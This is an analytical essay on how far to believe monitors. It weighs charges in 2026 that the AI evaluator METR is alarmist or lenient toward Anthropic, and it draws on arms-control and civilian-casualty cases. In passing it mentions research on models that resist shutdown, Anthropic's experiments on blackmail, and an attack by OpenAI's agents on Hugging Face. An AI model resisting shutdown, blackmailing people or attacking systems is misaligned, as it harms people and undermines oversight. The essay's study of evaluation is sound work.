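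A review of the book gives the example of jurors, who often believe witnesses they have never met. They don't need to know a witness's character, because lawyers can cross-examine the witness and prosecutors can bring perjury charges.

In the simplest version of the model, a speaker who shares the listener's interests tells the truth and one with opposing interests lies. If the speaker is fully informed and the listener thinks there is a 90% chance of shared interests, the statement's likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 10, or 9. At 60% the ratio falls to 1.5, and at 50% it is 1, which means the statement gives the listener no evidence either way.

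How far to believe a finding depends partly on whose interests the monitor shares. *Dilemmas of information and accountability* (2012) notes that people see grassroots charities as having common interests with aid donors, which makes the charities seem more trustworthy than governments or businesses. This gives donors a reason to trust the charities, but other readers share that reason only if they want what the donors want. A donor and a reader might both want to prevent a disaster, for example, but disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable.

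**Costly effort.** A monitor can show that it is sincere by spending money or effort that an insincere group would not. Rugmark, for example, certifies carpets made without child labour. Shoppers can't easily observe its work in distant workshops, so it also builds schools, according to *Credibility and compromises*, a chapter in *The Credibility of Transnational NGOs* (2012), edited by Peter Gourevitch, David Lake and Janice Gross Stein.

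Hard work is good evidence that a monitor is sincere but weak evidence that its findings are accurate. Karber's students worked for three years and still got the number of warheads badly wrong. A monitor with strong convictions may work the hardest, and those same convictions may bias its findings.

**Penalties for falsehood.** A penalty has to fall on the right errors, as well as being likely and reasonably quick. If the public blames a monitor for missing a disaster but soon forgets its false alarms, the monitor has a reason to raise the alarm more often. Such a penalty would push a neutral monitor's error rates toward those of the alarm-inclined monitor.

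**Outside verification.** If an outsider checked a random half of the alarm-inclined monitor's findings before publication and corrected any mistakes, the monitor would raise the alarm in 97.5% of real cases and 20% of false ones, and its alarm would lift belief to 55% instead of 37%. Outside verification is the most dependable of the four conditions because it can work even if the monitor's motives are bad. For instance, anyone could check the evidence that debunked the supposed nuclear facility in Tehran without knowing who paid the analysts.

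A good reputation can't replace these conditions. *Beyond virtue* (2012), the opening chapter of the book on NGOs, argues that most NGOs are virtuous but that virtue isn't always enough to make them credible. After September 2001, Western governments worried that the charity Islamic Relief was passing money to terrorists. The charity responded with institutional reforms to show that it followed the same practices as similar groups. Such reforms can reassure people about how a charity handles its money, but a monitor with excellent accounts could still have a high rate of false alarms.

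### When the error rates are guesses

The main objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows the error rates, especially for rare disasters. People can therefore assume a high rate of false alarms for a monitor they distrust and a low one for a monitor they support.

The answer does depend heavily on these guesses. If the monitor always detects 95% of real dangers, the results for different rates of false alarms are:

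| False-alarm rate | Belief after an alarm | Belief after a "no danger" report |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 1% |
| 20% | 54% | 2% |
| 40% | 37% | 2% |
| 60% | 28% | 3% |
| 80% | 23% | 6% |

How far to believe an alarm depends much more on the monitor's false-alarm rate than on its detection rate. If the monitor detected only 85% of real dangers instead of 95%, and its false-alarm rate stayed at 40%, belief in the danger after an alarm would fall only from 37% to 35%. How far to believe a "no danger" report depends mainly on the share of real dangers the monitor misses. If it missed 20% instead of 5%, its "no danger" report would leave an 8% chance of danger and be less reassuring than the neutral monitor's, so Calvert's result would no longer favour the alarm-inclined monitor.

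The starting belief matters too. The same alarm from the alarm-inclined monitor would raise a 5% belief to 11% and a 50% belief to 70%. Two readers can therefore agree about a monitor's reliability and still disagree about the danger. The odds form separates disagreement about the monitor's reliability from disagreement about how likely the danger was before the alarm.

Uncertainty about the error rates also makes repeated alarms less convincing. Suppose a reader thinks the false-alarm rate is equally likely to be 20% or 60%. For one alarm, they can use the average of 40%, which gives the same 37% as before. But a second alarm makes it more likely that the monitor is one that raises many false alarms. Two alarms would therefore raise belief to about 53%, rather than the 59% that a known rate of 40% would give, even if the monitor's mistakes were otherwise independent.

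More evidence may not settle such disputes. Richard Suen shows that people who disagree about a source's bias can go on disagreeing about the facts however many of its reports they read, even if the source is unbiased. Some can move further from the truth. For example, someone who suspects that a news outlet praises a vaccine most when it works least well will take the outlet's praise as a sign that the vaccine works poorly.

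This is a good reason to treat 37% as a rough estimate, but not to ignore the monitor, because ignoring it also relies on a guess about its error rates. A reader who gives an alarm no weight is assuming that the monitor would have been just as likely to raise it if there were no danger. If the monitor detects 95% of real dangers, it would also have to raise false alarms in 95% of cases where there is no danger. That might be true of a pure propaganda outlet, but it is a strong claim to make about a group based only on who funds it.

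A regulator can often make a decision knowing only a range for a monitor's error rates. If the false-alarm rate is between 20% and 60%, one alarm raises the estimated chance of danger to between 28% and 54%. The regulator facing a $20 million harm should take precautions whenever that chance is above 15%, so it should act wherever in the range the true figure lies. The regulator facing a $6 million harm needs a chance above 50%, which falls inside the range, so it should find out more about the monitor before spending anything.

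Readers can also guard against fooling themselves by estimating the monitor's error rates in writing before they see the report. If they choose a false-alarm rate only after an unwelcome alarm, and would have believed a reassuring finding from the same monitor without question, they should be suspicious of that rate.

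## Testing the charges against AI watchdogs funded by safety-focused donors

METR's critics disagree about what is wrong with it. Some think it exaggerates the dangers of AI because its backers fear them. Others think it is too easy on Anthropic because METR's staff and supporters have friends, investments or possible future jobs there. A third group, which wants AI development to slow down, worries less about METR's findings than about the respectability a company gains by giving METR access.

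### The donors and their stakes in Anthropic

Coefficient Giving is the largest safety-focused donor and the source of nearly 96% of Epoch AI's listed donations. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, who also gives in his own name. Together, the fund and Tallinn account for about 2.5% of Epoch AI's listed donations. Longview Philanthropy, based in London, advises wealthy people on their giving, so it can influence grants made in other people's names.

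These shares describe only one monitor. METR doesn't publish the size of its gifts, so outsiders can't work out what share of the field these donors fund. METR's funding also differs greatly from Epoch AI's. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant to METR was at most $548,000, about 4% of METR's revenue for the previous year, and even Gyges, one of METR's harshest critics, thinks it has mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient Giving.

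Several of these donors invested early in Anthropic. When the company announced its first large funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as a participant. It also named Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, whose philanthropy Schmidt Sciences now supports both METR and Epoch AI. The announcement does not show who still owns shares.

Forbes reported in 2025 that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved an Anthropic stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle. They would no longer profit from it personally, but a higher share price would still give them more to donate. Bass (2026), a commentator on X, put the stake at more than $7.7 billion. That figure is his own and would need a filing to support it, but a value in the billions is plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and it went public in November 2026 at $1.5 trillion,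 about 24 times as much. The stake would have grown by less than that because new shares issued in between would have diluted it.

### The dispute of September 2026

The attacks on METR began within days of Dario Amodei naming it as a possible embedded evaluator. On 14 September Bass called for Congress to investigate what he called the Anthropic Network. He described a loop in which Anthropic's growth enriches Good Ventures, which funds groups that warn about AI, including the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism on the subject. In his account, their warnings create demand for evaluators, and METR meets that demand but can't risk harming the company whose shares finance the whole loop.

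Senior Trump administration figures began targeting effective altruism the same week, according to Scribner (2026) in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. The movement was easy to link to both fear of AI and closeness to AI companies. Many of its adherents went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they thought AI could do great good or destroy humanity, as Forlini (2026) explained in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

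Gyges published the essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* on 16 September, and answered the question with a flat no. Unlike Bass, Gyges said little about alarmism. Gyges argued that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small to watch it, and powerless to insist on staying. METR had about 35 employees, few of whom worked directly on evaluating models, while Anthropic had thousands. Gyges especially objected to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who work for a government that can punish the bank.

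That objection is right about METR's powers, but Amodei presented the arrangement as a first step and asked governments to require other frontier AI companies to match it. Although METR isn't a regulator, readers can still learn something from its reports.

Two days later, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported on METR's personal ties. One of the lead outside investigators of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR. METR replied that it took no funding from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

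The dates support METR on the narrow point of timing. It published the investigation on 26 August, and Axios covered the appointment on 9 September. But board appointments usually follow some weeks of discussion, which could have overlapped with the investigation, and such a tie matters once discussions start. However, the tie is to OpenAI, which gains nothing from leniency toward Anthropic.

### Two charges that predict different errors

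Bass accused METR of alarmism and leniency in the same post. The two can be combined, because an evaluator could exaggerate what AI can do and still flatter one developer's handling of it. They make different predictions about particular findings:

| Finding | If fearful donors cause exaggeration | If ties to Anthropic cause leniency |
|---|---|---|
| How capable or dangerous AI is in general | Too high | No clear prediction |
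| How risky Anthropic's own models are | Too high | Too low |
| Anthropic compared with other developers | No clear prediction | Too favourable |

The middle row is the most useful because friendship with Anthropic is an unlikely reason to report that its risks are higher than it admits, and fear of AI is an unlikely reason to report that they are lower.

### The charge that fearful donors buy exaggeration

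This argument needs four premises: the donors believe AI could be catastrophic, they choose monitors who agree, those monitors report more danger than the evidence supports, and they would report less if someone else paid them.

The first premise holds. Coefficient Giving made its largest grants to Epoch AI to reduce risks from advanced AI, and Tallinn has spent years warning about those risks. The second mostly holds too. Bak-Coleman, who mapped the field's ties, gives Page Hedley as a typical example. Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a Georgetown University research centre that effective altruist donors had funded, and ran Longview's AI programme before co-founding Guidelight, one of the evaluators. People with such careers probably share some of their donors' views. Bak-Coleman allows for exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

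But a map of careers can't establish the other two premises, because it would look the same if every evaluator on it measured accurately. Readers have to examine the evaluators' findings to learn whether they exaggerate.

#### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR's best-known awkward finding came from a randomised trial in early 2025, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. They supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, such as bugs to fix, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude models.

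Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning researchers whom METR surveyed had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

METR published and promoted this result, though a group that exaggerates AI's abilities to please its donors would have had good reasons to bury it. The result suggested that AI was less useful for real programming than test scores implied, and therefore further from speeding up its own development, which is one of the outcomes METR was set up to watch for. It was also unwelcome to Anthropic, whose models most of the participants were using.

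Someone who thought it 50% likely that METR exaggerates would lower that to 27% after seeing this finding, if they assumed that an exaggerating group would publish such a finding 30% of the time and a straightforward group 80% of the time. Both rates are guesses, but it is hard to think of reasonable ones that would raise the probability.

The trial is better evidence against influence than against selection. METR may well have chosen to study AI's effect on programming because its staff already worried about where that effect might lead, and people who are sincerely worried can still run a fair experiment and publish a result that surprises them.

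METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, and the results it reported in February 2026 pointed the other way. Developers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in about 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

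METR warned readers not to rely on these numbers. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial would tend to understate the time saved. METR thought the true speed-up was likely larger, but said the data were weak evidence of its size and that it would redesign the experiment. METR had moved toward the more alarming view, as a sceptic could object, but it also published the reasons its own figures couldn't support a confident claim.

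#### Other studies of AI and programming

Companies that sell AI tools have measured the same thing, so results can be compared across funders. Peng and colleagues (2023) tested GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary. Cui and colleagues (2024), a team of academics and Microsoft researchers, pooled experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Paradis and colleagues (2024) ran a trial on Google's own engineers.

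| Study | Participants and work | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 programmers building a simple web server | 56% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs | 26% more tasks completed |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers on one assigned task | About 21% less time |
| Becker and colleagues (METR) | 16 developers on projects they knew well | 19% more time |

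Every study involving sellers of AI tools found that the tools helped, while the one study by a safety-funded group found that they didn't. If money explains any of this difference, the sellers' financial interest is a more likely cause than the safety group's funding.

Funding may explain none of the difference between the findings. METR's participants knew their projects better than any AI model could, and had less to gain from its suggestions. Cui and colleagues found larger benefits for less experienced developers, which fits that explanation. The studies' participants also used different tools on very different tasks. The comparison does rule out the idea that METR always gives AI more credit than everyone else does.

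#### METR's time horizons

The charge seems more plausible for METR's time horizons, because they are METR's most famous evidence of rapid progress. The mistake METR corrected in March 2026 had inflated the strongest models' horizons, as we would expect if the charge were true.

Other critics objected to how METR drew and explained the graph. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* complained that the graph's confidence intervals were huge, that the chart hid this, and that METR had too few long tasks. It also said METR had not tested the companies' own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, but withdrew that complaint because METR had tested them and found no difference. *How to game the METR plot* questioned whether METR's S-shaped curve suited the data, though its author admitted to not being a statistician. Both posts also praised METR's work, and the second partly blamed people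 who misread the graph.

Both appeared on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI. Transformer, the Tarbell Center's newsletter, also ran an article criticizing the graph. In the discussion below it, one participant accepted that the graph was decent evidence of AI improving at software engineering, but thought people already knew this. These examples are a problem for Bass's theory. Tarbell, one of the groups he accuses of spreading alarm with the donors' money, published criticism of the most alarming graph in the field.

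The UK's taxpayer-funded AI Security Institute has also measured AI's progress. In December 2025 it estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months. At the time, METR's data on models since 2023 showed a doubling time of about five and a half months for its own tasks, most of which involved software. METR's trend was steeper, as one would expect if the charge were true, but cybersecurity and programming are different skills, and AI could easily be improving faster at one than the other. The institute also supports METR, so the two are not entirely independent. Still, both found rapid, roughly exponential growth, so it is hard to dismiss that growth as an invention of private donors.

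Errors by other safety-funded groups don't make AI seem more alarming. Mistakes in the answer key for Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, would tend to make AI look worse at mathematics than it was, even though Epoch AI relies more heavily on a safety-focused donor than METR does. Ajeya Cotra and the AI Futures Project, who both take AI risk very seriously, admitted in 2026 that AI had progressed faster than they had forecast.

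So the third premise, that these monitors report more danger than the evidence supports, is not true in general, though it was true of METR's time horizons for a while. There is no evidence for or against the fourth premise, and nobody has made the before-and-after comparison with an unfunded monitor that could help settle it. The donors clearly affect which questions the field studies. With other donors, the field might spend more time on topics such as discrimination or the reliability of ordinary products.

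### The charge that ties to Anthropic buy leniency

Gyges considers METR's social ties to Anthropic the most serious problem, but also objects to METR's finances, including its free use of AI models, the companies' main product. Gyges doesn't suspect METR of reselling this access, and argues only that METR isn't independent if it accepts something worth perhaps millions of dollars. This premise holds, and "no cash from AI companies" is a true but incomplete answer to it.

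Bass's claim that METR is on Anthropic's payroll is wrong if he means it literally. His more careful claim is that METR depends on donors who depend on Anthropic. The case that METR depends on such donors is weak, because its known supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Audacious Project, whose backers are mostly ordinary large philanthropists. It is also doubtful that Coefficient Giving depends on Anthropic, since Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook and would survive Anthropic's collapse.

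Gyges also tries to trace Coefficient Giving's money to METR through the research institute RAND. Gyges writes that METR received about $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits that this can't be proved. No public record connects Coefficient Giving's gift to RAND with a payment to METR.

METR also has donors from outside effective altruism, but this is only partly reassuring, because they can still have a financial interest in what METR finds. Schmidt Sciences, for example, has no particular link to the movement, but Eric Schmidt was one of Anthropic's first investors and made his fortune at Google, which competes with Anthropic.

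Personal ties are easier to establish. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and has disclosed in his own writing that he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges adds that METR thanked Karnofsky in some early work and that several prominent METR employees used to hold senior roles at Coefficient Giving. METR also grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded and Coefficient Giving funded. METR itself has disclosed other ties, including one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic during the November assessment.

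These premises hold, and the job talks are the most worrying tie. The tie through Karnofsky is more remote, because he doesn't run METR's main source of money now.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that former employees are among the people best able to judge a model. Companies' choices since September support this. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, according to Mowshowitz, who thought all four were good picks. METR was already working inside Anthropic. Very few evaluators both understand a company's models and have no connection to the industry.

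The small pool explains why the ties exist, but it doesn't make them harmless. METR could follow the auditors' rule on pending job offers. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. This would cost little relative to METR's budget, and METR would no longer be the one judging what a reasonable outsider would think.

#### Has METR been lenient?

When METR disagreed with Anthropic in November about the early warning threshold, METR was the more worried of the two. That is the opposite of what would be expected if these ties softened METR's findings, which is the most important premise of the charge.

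METR's companion assessment also brought Anthropic some bad publicity. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted the assessment's finding of faster development with Amodei's public calls to slow down. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so a monitor favoring the company might have delayed publication.

A less generous reading is that METR disagreed about a threshold but gave Anthropic the verdict it needed most, that the risk was low. Outsiders can't easily test that verdict because Anthropic redacted evidence. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Friendship could affect such an uncertain judgement without anyone noticing.

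An earlier review is weaker evidence that METR resists pressure. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of their work. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review fairly lightweight. Such rights can still affect what the public sees, because readers would never hear of a review that the company blocked or a criticism that a reviewer left out to avoid a veto. The reviewers expected later work to be on different terms, and in November Anthropic had no veto over METR's conclusions.

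A better test would compare METR's treatment of Anthropic with its treatment of companies to which it has fewer ties. METR has already examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single report, using one method. If an evaluator with different ties repeated that work and ranked Anthropic much lower, METR would need to explain the difference. Present evidence confirms METR's ties to Anthropic but doesn't show that they affect its evaluations, and METR's clearest public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence against such an effect.

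#### The alternatives to donors

Evaluators outside this circle mostly work for fees. Curi mentions the defence contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI complained that many evaluations measure only performance and omit things such as how often a model creates security flaws. Some White House officials and AI executives also think the existing safety groups are too close to the top companies.

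*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, and that the company said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but the contract still follows the ordinary client-pays model. Someone who rejects METR because its donors once invested in Anthropic can hardly prefer an evaluator that Anthropic pays directly. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that has its own products and had recently experienced an AI attack.

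#### Anthropic's new wealth

The ties between Anthropic and AI charities will probably become stronger. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the price of its stock market debut (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company plans to put another 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows which causes they will choose.

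If the co-founders gave away 5% of the $112 billion each year and 1% of that went to AI watchdogs, the watchdogs would receive $56 million a year, about four times METR's 2024 revenue. Donors with no link to Anthropic could then account for only a small share of the watchdogs' funding, even if they gave as much as before.

METR's ban on gifts from employees of frontier AI companies would rule out direct donations. It is less clear what METR would do about a grant from a foundation set up by a co-founder, or a gift from someone who had left Anthropic with a fortune in its shares. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares, at a cost to shareholders large enough to appear in the figures it gave prospective investors. Because a matching gift comes from the company, a watchdog that accepted one could no longer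 say that it took nothing of value from AI companies except free use of their models.

Bak-Coleman expects defenders of the current system to say that donors have put their shares into charitable vehicles or that former employees have sold theirs. He thinks these answers don't address the problem, because the public has to judge the whole structure, in which investors fund charities, charities fund evaluators, and people move among all three. His argument is persuasive as a claim about whether evaluators appear independent. Even if METR were right about everything, it could still fail to convince people who see where its money originally came from.

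### The charge that evaluation lends companies respectability

Some people who want to restrict AI development think outside testing helps the companies. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay from inside ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, bases this view on three claims: testing has no workable way to make AI safer, it shifts the burden of proof away from the companies, and the evaluators are not independent of them. The third claim repeats the leniency charge, but the first two could be true even if METR were perfectly independent and accurate.

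Evaluations are supposed to improve safety by finding dangers that companies or governments then respond to. According to the essay, ControlAI finds a statement by leading experts about the risk of extinction more useful than technical results. When it does cite results, it now prefers Palisade's work on models that resist shutdown or Anthropic's own experiments on blackmail. That may be good advice for a campaign, but it doesn't show that evaluations have no effect, and at least one counterexample makes that claim too strong. In his own essay, Amodei linked to METR's investigation when he described the attack on Hugging Face, and he gave that attack as one of two reasons for slowing down. Still, one executive's essay is far from a change in what companies do.

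The argument about the burden of proof is stronger. A drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it. If an AI company can release a model unless somebody demonstrates a danger, the evaluator has to find the problem, usually with fewer staff, less time and less access than the company. A test that finds nothing may mean only that the evaluator didn't look in the right place, but the company can still announce that outsiders examined the model.

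Recent practice has shifted some of the burden back to AI companies. Anthropic first writes a risk report arguing that its models are acceptably safe, and METR then looks for weaknesses in the argument. But METR can't stop a release if it finds the argument unconvincing. The premise therefore holds for decisions about release, which the law leaves to the company, but holds less well for the reports.

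In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had never meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight. It described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and said its main aim was to develop the science of evaluation. METR's role has grown since then, and Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors invited the confusion that METR had tried to clear up.

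OpenAI's embedded assessments are a more recent example of monitoring that looked more respectable than its access justified. In September, Sam Altman pledged to admit evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements OpenAI signed in November but said they fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord, and didn't mention the pledge. Readers who saw only the assessors' names could easily have assumed the pledge had been kept.

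A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* thought the essay overstated its case but raised a related worry. Many people like evaluations because merely explaining facts seems cooperative and uncontroversial. If those facts leave powerful people calmer about AI than they should be, they may later regret having listened.

It is not yet known whether evaluations have this effect, but a fairly cheap experiment could settle the question. Researchers could show randomly chosen groups of people the same description of an AI model, with or without a statement that METR had examined it, and with either a mild or a critical finding attached. The charge would be right if people trusted the company more after learning that METR had examined the model, even when METR's finding was critical.

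## Why governments accept or dismiss a monitor's findings

Officials who read a monitor's report have to decide whether to believe it and whether to admit publicly that they do. Two academic accounts attribute their response to the qualities of the monitor and its work, but a simpler explanation is that governments accept the findings that suit them.

### Three explanations of acceptance

In *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), the sociologist Mark Suchman defined an organisation's legitimacy as a general belief that its actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by a society's norms, and distinguished three forms. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, as when a defence ministry supports a monitor whose reports help it. Moral legitimacy rests on approval of what the organisation does or how it does it. Cognitive legitimacy comes from being taken for granted, so many more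 people question a five-year-old nonprofit's right to issue forecasts than a national weather service's.

The second account comes from research on scientific advice about farming, water and fisheries. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), by David Cash and others, concluded that advice is more likely to be effective if its users find it credible, relevant and fairly produced. A companion paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), by Cash, Clark and colleagues, added that advice strong in two of these qualities can still fail if it falls seriously short in the third. The governments meant to use the Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, largely ignored it because it didn't answer the questions they faced.

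Funding can affect a monitor's credibility because people who can't check the science themselves look at who took part, which organisations were involved, and whether outside interests seem to have shaped the result. Cash and colleagues also warn that people who oppose an assessment's implications will play up uncertainty to damage its credibility. An official who complains about a monitor's evidence or funders may therefore be sincere, or may just dislike the conclusion.

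Suchman's scheme can't be tested against the plain explanation, because pragmatic legitimacy already includes it. The account by Cash and colleagues can be, because relevance differs from convenience. A report of civilian deaths is highly relevant to the air force that dropped the bombs, and very inconvenient. The two explanations make different predictions in only two of four situations:

| | Finding suits the government | Finding doesn't suit it |
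|---|---|---|
| Credible, relevant and fairly produced | Both predict acceptance | Quality predicts acceptance, self-interest predicts dismissal |
| Weak | Quality predicts dismissal, self-interest predicts acceptance | Both predict dismissal |

This test works only if we identify a government's interests before looking at its response. Otherwise we can always think of an interest that fits.

### The Chinese missile silos

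In June 2021 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies identified about 119 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in north-western China. A month later Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists announced another 110 near Hami. Until then China had only about 20 silos for intercontinental missiles, according to *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021). In August a US Air Force research institute publicised a third site with at least 29 silos.

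US officials welcomed the analysts' findings about China. Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear forces, tweeted that the public had discovered "what we have been saying all along", BusinessWorld reported. Its commander, Admiral Charles Richard, joked that he usually had to pay someone to do such work and suggested that the analysts keep looking, according to The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking*. Republicans in Congress cited the discovery as a reason to modernise the US arsenal faster.

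The discovery suited the Pentagon, which had warned of a Chinese build-up but published little of its evidence, leading some outsiders to doubt its estimates. The War Zone noted that the new images supported the Pentagon's case for expensive nuclear modernisation and seemed to win over some sceptics. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, described the admiral's response as "opportunistic enlistment", in which a government promotes independent work that fits its priorities but does not direct or coordinate it.

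But the finding was also sound. The Pentagon judged in its December 2025 report, quoted by Erickson (2025), that China had probably loaded more than 100 of the silos with missiles. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that China was still developing the three fields that year. The analysts also had a good record with the Pentagon, whose 2020 report to Congress had credited an earlier discovery of silos, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *China’s Expanding Missile Training Area*. Kristensen was also among the critics who had rejected the claim of 3,000 Chinese warheads in 2011, so it was hard to accuse him of always exaggerating the threat.

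The silos therefore fall in the top left of the table, where both explanations fit, so they are weak evidence that governments reward good monitoring.

Some politicians inferred more than the images showed. Vipin Narang, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out that China could build silos without filling them all, and move missiles between them. Mike Turner, a senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, nonetheless suggested that China was already deploying nuclear weapons to threaten the United States and its allies.

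China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the situation at Hami, and some Chinese media suggested that the silos were wind farms. Beijing has since described reports of its military build-up as efforts to smear it (Ali 2025, *China likely loaded more than 100 ICBMs in silo fields*). These responses fit the self-interest explanation, but they show little about how governments weigh evidence, because China already knew what it was building.

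### The North Korean missile bases

In November 2018 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published satellite images of Sakkanmol, a missile base that North Korea had never declared. CSIS estimated that the country had 15 to 20 missile operating bases and said it had located 13. *The New York Times* reported the findings as evidence of a "great deception".

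South Korea's government was trying to keep talks between Washington and Pyongyang alive, so it had a clear interest in calming the public. Presidential spokesman Kim Eui-kyeom said South Korean and American intelligence agencies had already been watching the sites in much more detail with military satellites, according to The Korea Times. His office called the existence of the sites "nothing new" (CNN, 2018). *S. Korea urges cautious attitude in handling missile information* (Lim, 2018) reported that the office also cautioned against disclosures that could cause misunderstanding or hamper the talks. President Trump, who wanted another summit with Kim Jong Un, also said the sites were nothing new and called the coverage fake news, according to The Washington Times (2018).

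Comparing these reactions with the reaction to the Chinese silos gives the clearest support for the self-interest explanation in any of these cases. Analysts in the Washington area or California made both discoveries using commercial images, and both times officials confirmed the physical facts and said they had already known them. Strategic Command meant this as an endorsement, while Seoul and Trump meant that people should stop paying attention. Credibility and novelty can't explain the difference, because officials accepted the facts in both cases and learned nothing new from either discovery. However, the silo finding supported a policy the government was pursuing, while the other finding threatened one.

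Seoul still had a point about the coverage. Its spokesman told reporters that North Korea had never promised to close Sakkanmol or signed an agreement requiring it to, according to Euronews (2018). Narang, who had no talks to protect, agreed that the word "deception" was highly misleading because there was no deal to violate, but he called the CSIS report excellent, according to The Nation's *How ‘The New York Times’ Deceived the Public on North Korea*. 38 North's *The New York Times’ Misleading Story on North Korean Missiles* (2018) made a similar complaint about the newspaper. 38 North had lost its South Korean government funding earlier that year, so it had no obvious reason to side with Seoul.

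CSIS had itself used the word "deception", but to describe how the North Korean army camouflages and moves its missiles, which any army might do to protect them from attack. Two months later, CSIS published another report on a base. This time, an article in 38 North's *Reports of “Secret” North Korean Missile Bases* (2019) criticised CSIS's own central thesis of North Korean deceit, but still recommended the report as an interesting collection of satellite images.

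The funding objection came from a journalist, Shorrock (2018), who attacked CSIS as deeply integrated with the military-industrial complex. CSIS does take money from arms companies, but this doesn't cast doubt on the existence of the missile base at Sakkanmol, which two governments confirmed. The companies could conceivably have influenced which country CSIS studied or how alarming its reports sounded. A funding objection is reasonable when it concerns parts of a report that the money could have changed, but using it to avoid the rest is a pretext.

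### Airwars and the Coalition

Airwars collected local reports of civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria and sent them to the US-led Coalition against Islamic State. The Coalition compared the reports with its own records and labelled each one credible or non-credible.

In 2017 the Coalition's former commander, Townsend, in *Response to Samuel Oakford on ForeignPolicy.com*, gave figures for the allegations it had received from Airwars. Later counts cover allegations from all sources. They come from CENTCOM, the US military command for the region, for one December during the campaign, from Air Force Times (2018) for September 2018, and from Responsible Statecraft's *US quietly releases new report on civilian casualties* (2022) for an update that March:

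| Count | Assessed | Rejected | Duplicates | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Townsend (Airwars only) | 270 | 258 | not given | at most 12 (4%) |
| CENTCOM, one December | 218 | 207 | 5 | 6 (3%) |
| September 2018 | 104 | 104 | 0 | 0 |
| March 2022 | 68 | 53 | 5 | 10 (15%) |

Townsend divided the 258 rejections into three groups. In 119 cases, the Coalition had made no strike near the reported location. In 60, the date and location were too vague to assess. The other 79 either lacked sufficient evidence or were still being assessed, so the Coalition had counted some unfinished assessments as rejections.

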